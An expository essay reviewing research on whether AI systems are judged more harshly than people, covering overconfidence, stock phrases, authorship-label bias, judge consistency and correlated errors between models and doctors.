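Overconfidence does harm only if someone believes it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared users' confidence in models' answers with the models' internal confidence, which can be estimated from the probabilities a model assigns to its words. Users' confidence was higher. Longer explanations raised it further, even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence narrowed the gap. Some of the harm therefore comes from how models express uncertainty, and developers can reduce that harm without making the models more knowledgeable.

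People can also write long, confident explanations of things that aren't true, and this study did not test whether readers would trust those less. A label experiment by Colombatto and Fleming, which Cash and colleagues cite, provides more direct evidence. People attributed more confidence to an AI than to another human, even when both gave the same response. If readers already assume a machine is confident, a model may need to express doubt more clearly than a person to have the same effect.

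In a second experiment by Sun and colleagues, participants answered questions, saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and could then revise their own. Those who also saw the model's stated confidence as a percentage went from 62% to 70% correct, but their confidence rose from 69% to 85%, so their overconfidence more than doubled. Compared with showing the answer alone, adding the percentage made participants more overconfident and did not significantly improve their accuracy.

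## Are stock phrases judged worse when a machine writes them?

Readers complain about chatbots' stock phrases, such as "a testament to", as well as their false statements. A stock phrase isn't an error the way a wrong date is, so how bad it seems depends largely on the reader. Models may use such phrases more than people do, or readers may mind them more when they think a machine wrote them. Researchers measure how often models use these phrases by counting them in large collections of text, but they need label experiments, which present the same text as written by a person or by a machine, to find out how readers react.

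### Ready-made language in people and models

Writers and speakers often use ready-made word combinations, such as "on the other hand", instead of building a sentence word by word. In *The Idiom Principle and the Open Choice Principle*, Warren and Erman (2000) found that these combinations made up, on average, about half of the spoken and written language they studied. They concluded that linguists cannot treat such combinations as marginal.

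Stock phrases are also useful. Research reviewed in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) found that people read familiar phrases faster than new ones, and that language learners rely on familiar phrases more than native speakers do.

Models still use some stock phrases far more than people do. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave 13 models the first 500 words of 500 samples of modern British English and had them continue each one. "Testament to" appeared 222 times per million words in the AI texts and 7 times per million in the original human collection. The longer phrase "a testament to the" appeared 163 times per million words in the AI texts and never in the human ones.

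The phrase was rare or absent in models that had only been pretrained. It appeared mainly in models later trained to follow requests, across several companies. Models therefore don't seem to have simply copied the habit from human writing. Milička and colleagues suggest that companies often use text from other models in this later training, which could spread a phrase from one model to the next.

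"Testament to" was already notorious when the researchers counted it, so the gap is weak evidence about stock phrases in general. The newest model they tested was GPT-4.5, from early 2025. Models also differed widely. In a parallel set of Czech texts, GPT-4.5 used repeated four-word sequences much less than two Gemini models, one of which sometimes got stuck repeating the same text.

*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) counted every sequence of up to four words, instead of picking a notorious phrase, in a memoir that ChatGPT generated in 2022 and an equally long excerpt from *The Education of Henry Adams*, an American autobiography. In Adams's text, the number of different four-word sequences was 98.9% of the total, so he almost never repeated one. The figure for ChatGPT was 75.6%. ChatGPT wrote "as an AI" 110 times, while Adams's most common three-word sequence, "he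 could not", occurred 22 times.

Adams is a demanding standard for any writer, and an AI has an obvious reason to write "as an AI" in a memoir. But Massaro also compared two mixed collections of 8 million words each, and the figures were 88.7% for people and 68.8% for models. People also fell back on "one of the most", but about a third as often as the models did (870 times, compared with 2,787).

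Sentences can follow a formula even when their words differ. "The detective finds a hidden letter" and "A widow buys the old house" share the pattern article, noun, verb, article, adjective, noun. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, searched plot summaries for common patterns like this and found at least one in 96.7% of the AI plots and 77.3% of the human plots.

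A common template is therefore weak evidence that a machine wrote a plot. It is also weak evidence that an idea is dull. Lu and colleagues found that unconventional solutions to practical problems contained common templates slightly more often than conventional ones (38.7% against 31.9%).

Models don't overuse every rhetorical device. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) reports that models used three-part lists nearly twice as often as human experts, but that people used considerably more rhetorical questions.

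### Repetition in one text and sameness across many

If 100 students each begin an essay with "In today's fast-paced world", no single essay repeats the phrase, but the teacher who marks them all will soon tire of it. A novel whose characters "shrug" on every page is repetitive on its own, even if no other book overuses the word.

Massaro's comparison of memoirs measured repetition within a text. A rate per million words, like the one for "testament to", doesn't distinguish between a few texts that repeat a phrase and many that use it once.

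*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) measured how similar LLM-written stories are to one another. For the median model, between 2.7% and 4.4% of stories began with the same four words, and for the most repetitive model, 22% did. Someone who reads only one of that model's stories might find the opening perfectly good, since the repetition is visible only across many stories. Banning an overused name or phrase may not help much. When the researchers banned the character name Elara, the name Hemlock became more common.

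*Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found a similar pattern in news writing. Grammar varied little from one model to another, and people's grammar differed more from each other's than from a model's. A journalist's grammar may therefore look no more unusual beside a model's than beside a colleague's, even though journalists as a group vary much more than models do.

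Some of the sameness comes from how people use the models. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) compares a generic request for a story to a tourist's phrasebook, and reports preliminary findings that the same model writes very different fiction when the prompting and working method change. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) used elaborate prompts to produce 1,400 chapters and compared their vocabulary with that of 258 prize-nominated novels. It describes the differences as modest, though the AI chapters used "not" unusually often.

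Readers can fairly criticise a model for using the same phrases across many texts, especially if it writes for millions of people. The criticism is weaker when applied to a single text, because the reader of one condolence letter sees the same tired phrase whether a neighbour or a chatbot wrote it.

### The same text under a different label

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) tested how authorship labels affect judgments of literary style. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 rewrote the story in 30 of these styles, and 556 people and 13 AI models chose whether Queneau's or GPT-4's version better matched the style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels.

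| Labels on the two texts | People who chose GPT-4's version | AI judges that chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels raised the share choosing GPT-4's version by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among the AI judges. All 13 models favoured the human label, each more strongly than people did on average. Haverals and Martin suggest that training on human preferences teaches models to defer to people.

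The human label named Queneau, so some of the effect may reflect a famous author's reputation. The researchers got similar results with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they ran that test only on AI judges. We therefore don't know how much of the 13.7-point effect would remain if people saw an unknown human's name.

One exercise had an objective rule, to avoid the letter "e". Queneau's version, in English translation, followed the rule, while GPT-4's broke it nine times. Among the AI judges, 29% chose the faulty text when it was labeled as AI-written and 64% when it was labeled as human-written. Human judges showed the opposite pattern, as 39% (12 of 31) chose it under the AI label and 18% (6 of 33) under the human label. These human groups are small, but their choices give no sign that people excused the broken rule when they thought a person had written the text.

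The AI judges also explained their choices, and Haverals and Martin compared each judge's explanations of the same pair of texts under correct and swapped labels. When both explanations discussed whether the writing was inventive or formulaic, the judge switched sides on that point in 13.1% of cases, compared with about 30% for arguments about vocabulary or obeying a rule. This was therefore one of the less common reversals, although Haverals and Martin write in their discussion that features which seem valuable under a human label look formulaic under an AI label. Models' explanations can also be wrong about what drove a choice, so the 13.1% measures only changes in what the judges wrote, which may differ from their actual reasons.

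Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable penalty for naming an AI as the author of very short fiction. They showed each of 254 Americans one of two 200-word stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and said that the author was J. Taylor, said that it was Claude, or gave no name. The average rating for creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend was 4.72 out of 7 under the human name, 4.52 under Claude's and 4.37 with no name. These differences could easily be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a small penalty.

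The two experiments asked for different judgments. Queneau's readers had to choose between two texts, so a slight preference for human work could decide their choice if they were nearly indifferent. A rating scale lets readers give both texts the same score. Readers' attitudes may also cancel out in an average. In the short-fiction experiment, people who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the story under Claude's name, while enthusiasts showed little or no such reluctance.

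Judgments of the author can change much more than judgments of the text. In Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, 261 people in Japan read texts by fictitious authors and rated the authors. The researchers then said that AI had generated or edited some share of the text, from 0% to 100%, and asked for new ratings. (AI had in fact written all the texts, with light human correction.)

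Ratings of the writers' trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability fell further as the stated share rose. People who wrote personal messages, such as thank-you letters, lost about half a point more per question in likability, on a seven-point scale, than people who wrote factual descriptions, but they lost less in competence.

Participants explained their new ratings in 929 usable comments, and 132 of these complained of a mechanical, cold or unnatural style. They had read the same text before the disclosure. Some may have disliked the style all along, but others probably noticed it, or began to mind it, only once they knew about the AI. That is close to judging the same phrase worse because of its source, but the comments can't show how often it happened.

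A direct test would show readers the same cliché, labelled as either human or AI writing, and ask how much it bothered them. None of these experiments did that. They provide evidence of a bias against AI-labelled writing in some settings, but they don't show that readers judge stock phrases more harshly under an AI label.

### AI reviewers and degrees of AI use

A label can also mention AI without naming it as the author. In October and November 2026, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, 2026) took 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and changed only the statement of how the authors had used AI. Six AI reviewers rated the versions from 0 to 10.

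When the statement mentioned AI help with writing, code or research, no reviewer's ratings differed significantly from those given under a statement of no AI use. The average differences ranged from −0.07 to +0.13 points. The experiment was precise enough that a penalty of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

When the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, three of the six reviewers gave significantly lower ratings. In a simulated conference that accepted the top 27.4% of papers, those three rejected more of the papers they had initially accepted, by 8 to 18 percentage points compared with a repeat review alone. All six reviewers gave lower ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything. The drop ranged from 0.22 to 4.12 points, depending on the reviewer and the form of the review.

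Part of that last penalty may have arisen because the statement about an AI author was the only one admitting AI use in which no human took responsibility for the paper. Leysen and colleagues did not test human reviewers, but they cite a study in which machine learning experts compared abstracts written by people, generated by AI, or edited by AI. Experts who knew how each abstract was produced rated all three kinds higher than those who had to guess, and most often preferred the AI-edited version.

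### What a label can reasonably change

A defender of the stricter standard can reply that a label carries information. Participants in the short-fiction experiment estimated that the story took about 148 minutes to create when it was attributed to a human and 6 minutes when it was attributed to Claude. They were surely right that Claude writes faster than a person. They also enjoyed the story more when they thought it had taken longer, regardless of the label.

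Whether effort should matter depends on what the reader is judging. People usually send thank-you letters to show gratitude, and taking the time to write is part of showing it. "Words cannot express my gratitude" is therefore weaker evidence of gratitude if a chatbot wrote it than if the sender chose the phrase. Several of the Japanese participants objected to AI in apologies for similar reasons. Trusting the sender less is then an asymmetric standard but not a double standard, because the two cases differ in a relevant way.

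The reply is much weaker when the reader is judging the words themselves. A reader can see whether a manual's instructions are clear, and learning that they took six minutes to write doesn't make them less clear. Similarly, a phrase that seemed natural doesn't become mechanical when the reader learns that a machine wrote it. Marking it down as bad prose for that reason is a double standard, though the reader may still have good reason to think less of the author.

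Scientific papers lie between these cases, because a reviewer can read the argument but usually doesn't watch the experiments. If a paper says that an AI agent ran them, that could be a reason for doubt. Leysen and colleagues accept this, but argue that doubt should lead a reviewer to check the code and data. The AI reviewers in their study lowered the rating without checking anything. The argument is good where checking is possible. A reviewer without access to the data may have to rely partly on how trustworthy the method is, but should then be equally cautious about human methods with a similar record of errors.

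### Human writers under suspicion

Works often carry no label, so readers guess who made them, and their guesses are linked to what they like. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or by AI. Among the 9,152 people who judged their own favourite, those who had picked a given picture as their favourite were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call it human than those who had not. The link was similar for human and AI pictures.

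Chen and colleagues can't tell whether people liked pictures because they thought a human had made them, or thought a human had made them because they liked them. If liking a picture does affect the guess, readers would likewise attribute bad or formulaic writing to a machine, which would harm human authors whose work is misattributed.

Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, studied 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers and found that reviewers suspected AI authorship in 4.4% of them. One reviewer thought most of a 2018 book was AI-generated, and another wrote that a 2019 book read as if copied from ChatGPT. Both books came out before ChatGPT existed. Dibia concludes that "AI-generated" is becoming shorthand for formulaic writing.

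All six accusations in the computer security category were against guides to certification exams. These guides are formulaic because they follow the published exam objectives. Other suspicions rested on stronger evidence, such as AI-generated pictures or an author who apparently didn't exist. But of the 36 accusations that Dibia could classify, seven included no evidence.

Some people are very good at recognising AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, had people read 300 articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half from AI models. Five readers who often used AI for writing tasks judged every article, and their majority verdict was wrong only once, when it mistook an AI article for a human one.

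Four readers who didn't use AI for writing judged 60 of the articles. They correctly identified 57% of the AI articles but also labeled about half of the human ones as AI. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. They tended to treat any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, whereas the experienced readers knew which words models overuse, including "testament" and "crucial".

Stock phrases can therefore be evidence of authorship to someone who knows them, but a vote among five such readers is safer than one reader's judgment. Individual experienced readers wrongly labeled between 1% and 12% of the human articles as machine-written, or 5.6% on average. One of them identified only five of the 30 articles by OpenAI's o1-Pro, and none of the 30 that the model had written to sound more human.

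Judging a text by a single phrase is even riskier. Milička and colleagues found 222 occurrences of "testament to" in AI texts for every 7 in the same amount of human text. If AI wrote one text in 100 and all the texts were equally long, there would be 99 × 7 = 693 occurrences in human texts for every 222 in AI texts, so people would account for about three-quarters of them. If AI wrote half the texts, people would account for only about 3%. The phrase can therefore be good evidence of AI writing on a website full of AI text but poor evidence in a class where hardly anyone uses AI.

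Russell and colleagues took their human articles from publications such as the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*. The low rate of false accusations against professional journalists may not hold for students and people writing in a second language. Their writing may be easier to mistake for a machine's, particularly since language learners rely more on stock phrases.

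## Are models less consistent than people?

Critics complain that models write too uniformly and judge too erratically. A chatbot that marks the same essay twice may give it different marks. Miessler replied that a hundred security experts would disagree with one another too. Researchers have measured such disagreement, mostly in tasks that both people and models do, such as marking exams, sorting documents and choosing the better of two texts.

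### Measuring agreement

*Self-consistency* is how often one judge, human or model, gives the same verdict on the same case twice. *Inter-rater agreement* is how often different judges give the same verdict on the same case. A teacher who gives an essay 60 in March and 75 in April has poor self-consistency. If one teacher always gives it 60 and another always gives it 75, each is self-consistent, but their inter-rater agreement is poor.

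Judges can also agree by luck. Suppose two judges each approve 90% of loan applications at random, without reading them. They both approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the applications and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82%. Researchers correct for this:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the judges start reading the applications and agree on 91%, their corrected agreement is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative score is worse than chance. Cohen's *kappa* applies this formula to two judges. Krippendorff's *alpha* extends the idea to any number of judges and can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) describes 0.8 as the usual threshold for good agreement. People who compared chatbot conversations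 for one benchmark agreed 83% of the time by a raw measure, but their alpha was only 0.48.

### How much professionals disagree

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) define noise as unwanted variation in judgments that should be identical. At an insurance company they describe, executives expected two underwriters' prices for the same case to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. The same person's judgments also vary. Wine judges who unknowingly tasted the same wines again gave identical scores only 18% of the time.

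Scientific reviewers also disagree a lot. In 2014, the NeurIPS conference sent 166 submitted papers to two independent committees, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2021 repeat with about five times as many papers found similar disagreement. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers, they would still have agreed on 75% of them, mostly on rejections. They would agree on 62.5% by chance alone, so their agreement corrected for chance would be only 0.33.

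Survey researchers have long known that the wording of a question affects people's answers. For example, people are more willing to say that the government should "not allow" something than that it should "forbid" it. They also tend to favour the first options when they read a list and the last ones when they hear it (*GYROval*, 2026). But *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes order effects in human surveys as "generally modest", and some human answers are quite stable. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) reports that people's scores on a standard personality questionnaire correlate at 0.76 to 0.84 with their scores eight weeks later.

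### Why a model's answers vary

A model's answers vary partly because it picks its words with some randomness, which developers control with a setting called *temperature*. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable next piece of text, but small differences in how computers group and round the calculations can still change the answer.

The other source of variation is the wording of the prompt. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models selected genes for further study. Their selections were highly stable when the researchers repeated a prompt, but changed between two similar prompts. Some of the change may have been appropriate, because the prompts differed slightly in emphasis. Rerunning an identical prompt can therefore make a model look more dependable than it will be for users who word the question differently.

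Unlike a model in a new conversation, people who are retested may remember their first answer and repeat it. Researchers can wait several weeks before retesting, but by then people's opinions may have changed for good reasons.

### Three examiners and 26 models

A mock Thai bar examination provides the closest thing to a matched comparison. Akarajaradwong and colleagues collected answers to three questions on company and partnership law from eight models and 42 people preparing for the bar. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council each gave the same 15 answers a mark out of 10. Twenty-six models also marked these answers, using the same questions, marking rules and official solutions as the examiners. The main comparison is between the examiners and three leading models, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro.

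| Answers marked | Alpha among three examiners | Alpha among three models |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Ten answers to the first and third questions | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Five answers to the second question | −0.34 | 0.68 |

The gap comes almost entirely from three answers to the second question. They reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that is decisive in the official solution. The marking rules give 0 to 1 for a right conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, but leave it unclear which range applies when that citation is missing. One examiner gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2. The other two gave them 6 to 8, and the three models 5.5 to 7.

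Without the strict examiner, alpha for the other two examiners was 0.76, about the same as for the models. The alpha of 0.36 for all three is therefore mostly due to one person consistently reading an unclear rule in the same way, and is poor evidence that examiners mark erratically. The estimate of 0.36 is also very uncertain (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.71).

Of the 26 models, 22 marked the disputed answers in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and three fell between the two readings. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, and it gave one of the three answers 5.5. Most of the models therefore followed the majority reading, although the rules allow both. Candidates would probably welcome marks that don't depend on who is marking. But the examiners' disagreement shows the Bar Council that its rules have a gap, which it could easily miss if it used only the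 three leading models. If the majority reading were mistaken, a second model would be unlikely to catch the error.

The three leading models also mostly reproduced their own marks at temperature zero, with alphas between 0.88 and 1.00 across three further runs. The study has no equivalent figure for the examiners.

Other comparisons measure how well models agree with people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports on 14 studies in which people sorted texts into categories. In the seven studies where people agreed most with each other, their average alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.61, and every model except the oldest agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, people's average alpha was 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at between 0.29 and 0.44. A model's error rate against human labels on tasks like these partly measures how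 unclear the task is.

In a South African hospital study, AI models agreed with panels of experts more closely than a second panel of experts did. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) had panels of specialists score 300 AI-written diagnoses from 1 to 5. A jury of three models scored the same diagnoses, and a second human panel rescored 30 of them. For diagnostic accuracy, the jury's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the original panels' scores, compared with 0.40 for the second panel's scores.

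The difference nearly disappeared on kappa (0.44 against 0.41), which also accounts for the scores themselves. The jury mostly ranked the diagnoses similarly to the original panels but scored them about a point lower. Averaging three models' scores may also have given the jury an advantage, and there were only 30 cases. Still, these results don't support the idea that models are generally less consistent with experts than experts are with each other.

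### One judge asked fifty times

AI developers often use one model to judge another's answers, so it matters whether the judge would give the same verdict again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini which of two answers was better for each of 29 questions, repeating each question 50 times. On average, a judge gave its most common verdict on a question 86% of the time. The two models' most common verdicts agreed on 76% of the questions (kappa = 0.51).

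Yagubyan compares these figures with 81% and 66% agreement among people in two earlier projects. But those percentages measure agreement between different people, so their counterpart is the 76%. The 86% has no human counterpart there, because nobody asked the same person twice. It is also a generous measure, because if a judge's verdicts on a question split 86 to 14, two of them picked at random will match only 0.86² + 0.14² = 76% of the time.

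The test was deliberately hard, since both answers to each question were good. Yagubyan also shuffled their order between repeats, so some of the changes in verdict probably came from order rather than chance. At temperature zero, consistency rose from 86% to 95%. It also varied widely by question. The judges departed from their usual verdict 3% of the time on about half the questions and 24% of the time on the rest.

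Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each on the same material. When the models judged whether summaries were faithful to the original articles, agreement between a model's own runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. Agreement was lower when the models compared chatbot conversations, at 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56 respectively. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of the conversations.

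These results are poor by the usual threshold of 0.8, but the benchmarks contained no data on whether people would repeat their own verdicts, as Haldar and Hockenmaier point out. Critics who call models unreliable on this evidence hold them to a threshold that nobody has tested people against on the same task. People's agreement with each other can also change a lot with preparation. On another set of summaries, experts' agreement rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second.

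A judge can also be inconsistent within a single case. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) compared experts and models that assessed people with neurodevelopmental disorders for disability benefits. In both groups, decisions to grant the benefit were not significantly related to the same judge's ratings of how well people functioned.

### Answers that change with a bracket

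Random variation is easy to find in people, but some of the things that change a model's answer seem too trivial to affect a person. Lin describes research on moral dilemmas by Oh and Demberg (2025), in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. Rephrasing the instruction "Respond with one word only." as a question also changed their judgments. A survey respondent who treats "forbid" as harsher than "not allow" is at least responding to a difference in tone, but the choice of labels has no bearing on whom to save.

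*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested this more broadly. It changed survey questions in ways known to sway people and in ways that should make no difference, such as adding typos. All nine models' answers shifted significantly after some of the meaningless changes, and none of the models reproduced the full set of known human biases. Order also affected answers in a study cited by *GYROval*, where GPT-4 chose the option in one position up to 92% of the time.

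Most of these studies assume that the same changes would not affect people, instead of testing this. The assumption is plausible, and the analogy experiments described earlier support it for answer order, which affected GPT-4 but not people. Treating this kind of inconsistency as worse than ordinary human noise is therefore not a double standard, at least for the models that show it. Someone who relies on such a model's moral advice may get an answer that depends on how they formatted the question.

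Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) reply in *Flaw or Artifact?* that researchers' scoring methods have exaggerated the problem. They gave seven models the same test questions in 12 prompt formats. On school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under a common method that compares the probabilities a model assigns to the options. When another model instead judged whether Gemma 2's written answers were right, the standard deviation in accuracy across prompts fell from 28 percentage points to half a point.

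Human graders checked a sample from six benchmarks. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either right under all 12 prompts or wrong under all 12. An independent 2.6% chance of a different result under each prompt would produce that figure (0.974¹² ≈ 0.73). On a set of very difficult science questions, the share was only 52%.

The reply is convincing for tests with right answers, where a model that can answer correctly can be expected to do so under any prompt. It explains less about the moral dilemmas, where changing the labels reversed the model's choice.

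Much of the worst evidence comes from older models. The survey study dates from 2023, Yagubyan's judges were small models from 2024 and 2025, and Haldar and Hockenmaier did not test the leading commercial models of their time. Newer results are mixed:

- *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added informal spellings and similar clutter to texts that models were judging. One type of clutter changed 12% of a Llama model's verdicts but only about 2% of a GPT model's, and newer or larger judges were generally steadier.
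- *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes, found that reversing the order of the answer options barely changed models' average scores.
- *Beyond Marginal Distributions* found that reversing the options moved average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), from October 2026, reports that prompts with seemingly identical instructions still led models to prefer different items, usually for no obvious reason.

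Models are therefore still sensitive to trivial changes, but figures from GPT-4 or Llama 2 are poor estimates of how sensitive current models are.

### Consistently wrong

A perfectly consistent judge can still be useless. Lin's example is a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which shows its maximum reading every time and gives little information about how hot the water is.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found something similar in two small, old models that scored 300 AI-written responses from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B gave 97% of the responses exactly the same score in all three runs, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92%. Yet these consistent scores correlated only weakly with the average of nine human raters (0.28 and 0.34), and Llama's were 23 points too high on average. The human raters agreed with each other unusually well, with an average correlation of 0.97, so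 disagreement among them can't explain the gap.

Making a judge more consistent can make it slightly less accurate. When Haldar and Hockenmaier turned off random sampling, their models gave the same verdict every time, but accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. Letting each model vary and taking the majority of three verdicts raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points over a single run. But voting can't correct a judge like Llama 3 8B that makes the same mistake every time.

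## When is a stricter standard for AI justified?

Asking Llama 3 8B the same question three times helped little because it kept repeating its mistakes. A patient who gets both a first and a second opinion from the same model could have the same problem. Critics who want a stricter standard for AI also point to how strange its errors are, how many people one flaw can affect, how hard it is to hold anyone responsible, and how easily developers could fix it.

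These differences between people and AI may all be relevant, but they don't all justify the same kind of strictness. One may justify a hospital tolerating fewer errors from a program than from a doctor, while another may justify only testing the program more thoroughly or giving patients more *recourse*, meaning ways to get an error corrected or be compensated for it.

### Second opinions that repeat the first

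Suppose a doctor gets the diagnosis wrong in 5% of cases and a model gets it wrong in 3%. A patient who will hear only one opinion should prefer the model. A patient who will hear two cares more about how often both are wrong. If both advisers have the same error rate, *p*, that chance is

P(both wrong) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two advisers' errors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same cases. The first term is how often both would err by coincidence. The second adds their *correlated errors*, which a second opinion doesn't catch because both advisers err on the same cases.

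The case for tolerating fewer errors from AI is strong when a second check by the same model would repeat the errors of the first. Suppose two doctors each err in 5% of cases and their errors are independent. Both will be wrong in 0.05² = 0.25% of cases. A model with a 3% error rate that always errs on the same cases will be wrong twice in 3% of them, which is 12 times as often. To match the pair of doctors, the model could be wrong in no more than 0.25% of cases, one-twentieth of each doctor's own error rate.

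But this depends on the doctors making errors independently. If their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability 0.0025 + 0.0475ρ, which exceeds the model's error rate of 0.03 once ρ passes about 0.58. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) followed up 106,093 Dutch breast scans that radiologists had read in pairs. One radiologist alone missed 36.1% of the cancers, and two missed 31.2%, even if either could refer the woman for more tests. Two independent readers would have missed only 13%, so the radiologists' ρ was about 0.79. With that correlation, the two doctors in the example would both be wrong in 4% of cases, and the model would be the better choice.

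The radiologists were probably less alike than the 0.79 suggests. The second could see the first's verdict, though they aimed not to look before deciding. Some of the cancers also developed after the scan, so nobody could have spotted them. Even so, doctors clearly share many errors. Adding two radiographers, the staff who take the scans, to one radiologist would have caught 87 more cancers, compared with 38 for adding a second radiologist. Readers with different training may make better partners, although the larger gain may also reflect that there were two radiographers and that they wanted to refer more women.

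Models from different companies make many of the same errors, which limits how much consulting a different model can help. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them.

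The 60% figure measures how often two wrong answers match, not how often both models are wrong, so it isn't ρ. Kohli (2026) measured ρ in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39 on the main set of 1,000 items. If the correlation were the same in diagnosis, two different models with 3% error rates would both be wrong in about 1.2% of cases. That is much lower than the rate from asking one model twice, but still about five times the rate for two independent doctors.

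Kohli also converts the correlation into a number of independent votes. For *k* judges with correlation ρ, that number is *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ), so nine models with a correlation of 0.39 count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Ten human judgments counted as between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset. But the method probably favoured the humans, both because their figures came from sampling pooled answers, which could hide errors that particular people share, and because the answer key was the majority view of the same pool.

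Other researchers have found the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten model judges were worth 3.5 independent ones. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026), a panel of 32 models was worth between two and six independent human labels, depending on the measure. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model (90.5%).

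A hospital can also pair a model with a doctor. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a study by Zöller and co-authors that gave physicians and models the same 2,133 written cases. A physician and a model had less overlap in their errors than two models did. But the pair can lose this advantage if one sees the other's answer before answering. In another study the paper cites, a model listed every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered second, and in 3% when it answered first.

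Amoei and colleagues want each hospital to measure how often the clinician and the model are wrong on the same case before it adopts a model. In their invented example, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases, the model in 7.5% and both in 1.5%, about twice the 0.71% that independent errors would produce. They suggest rejecting a model if this overlap is more than 1.2 times what independence predicts. Such an audit requires many cases. At these error rates, a clinician and model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

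Shared errors justify a lower error limit for AI when one model replaces several people who would have checked each other's work. If a patient would have seen only one doctor anyway, no second opinion is lost, so shared errors are not a reason for a lower limit.

### Errors that nobody thinks to check

Schneier and Sanders argue that societies have spent centuries building safeguards around typical human mistakes. For example, they note that casinos rotate their dealers because tired dealers make mistakes, and surgical teams count their instruments so that none stay inside the patient. If AI makes different mistakes, the same safeguards will miss more of them.

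In the library example, suppose 20 of the 100 questions are about chemistry and all eight of the librarian's errors are in those answers. A colleague who checks those 20 answers will catch every error. If the chatbot's eight errors are scattered at random, a colleague who checks 20 of its answers will catch 1.6 errors on average and miss 6.4. The library would have a good reason to accept fewer errors from the chatbot, unless its staff can check every answer.

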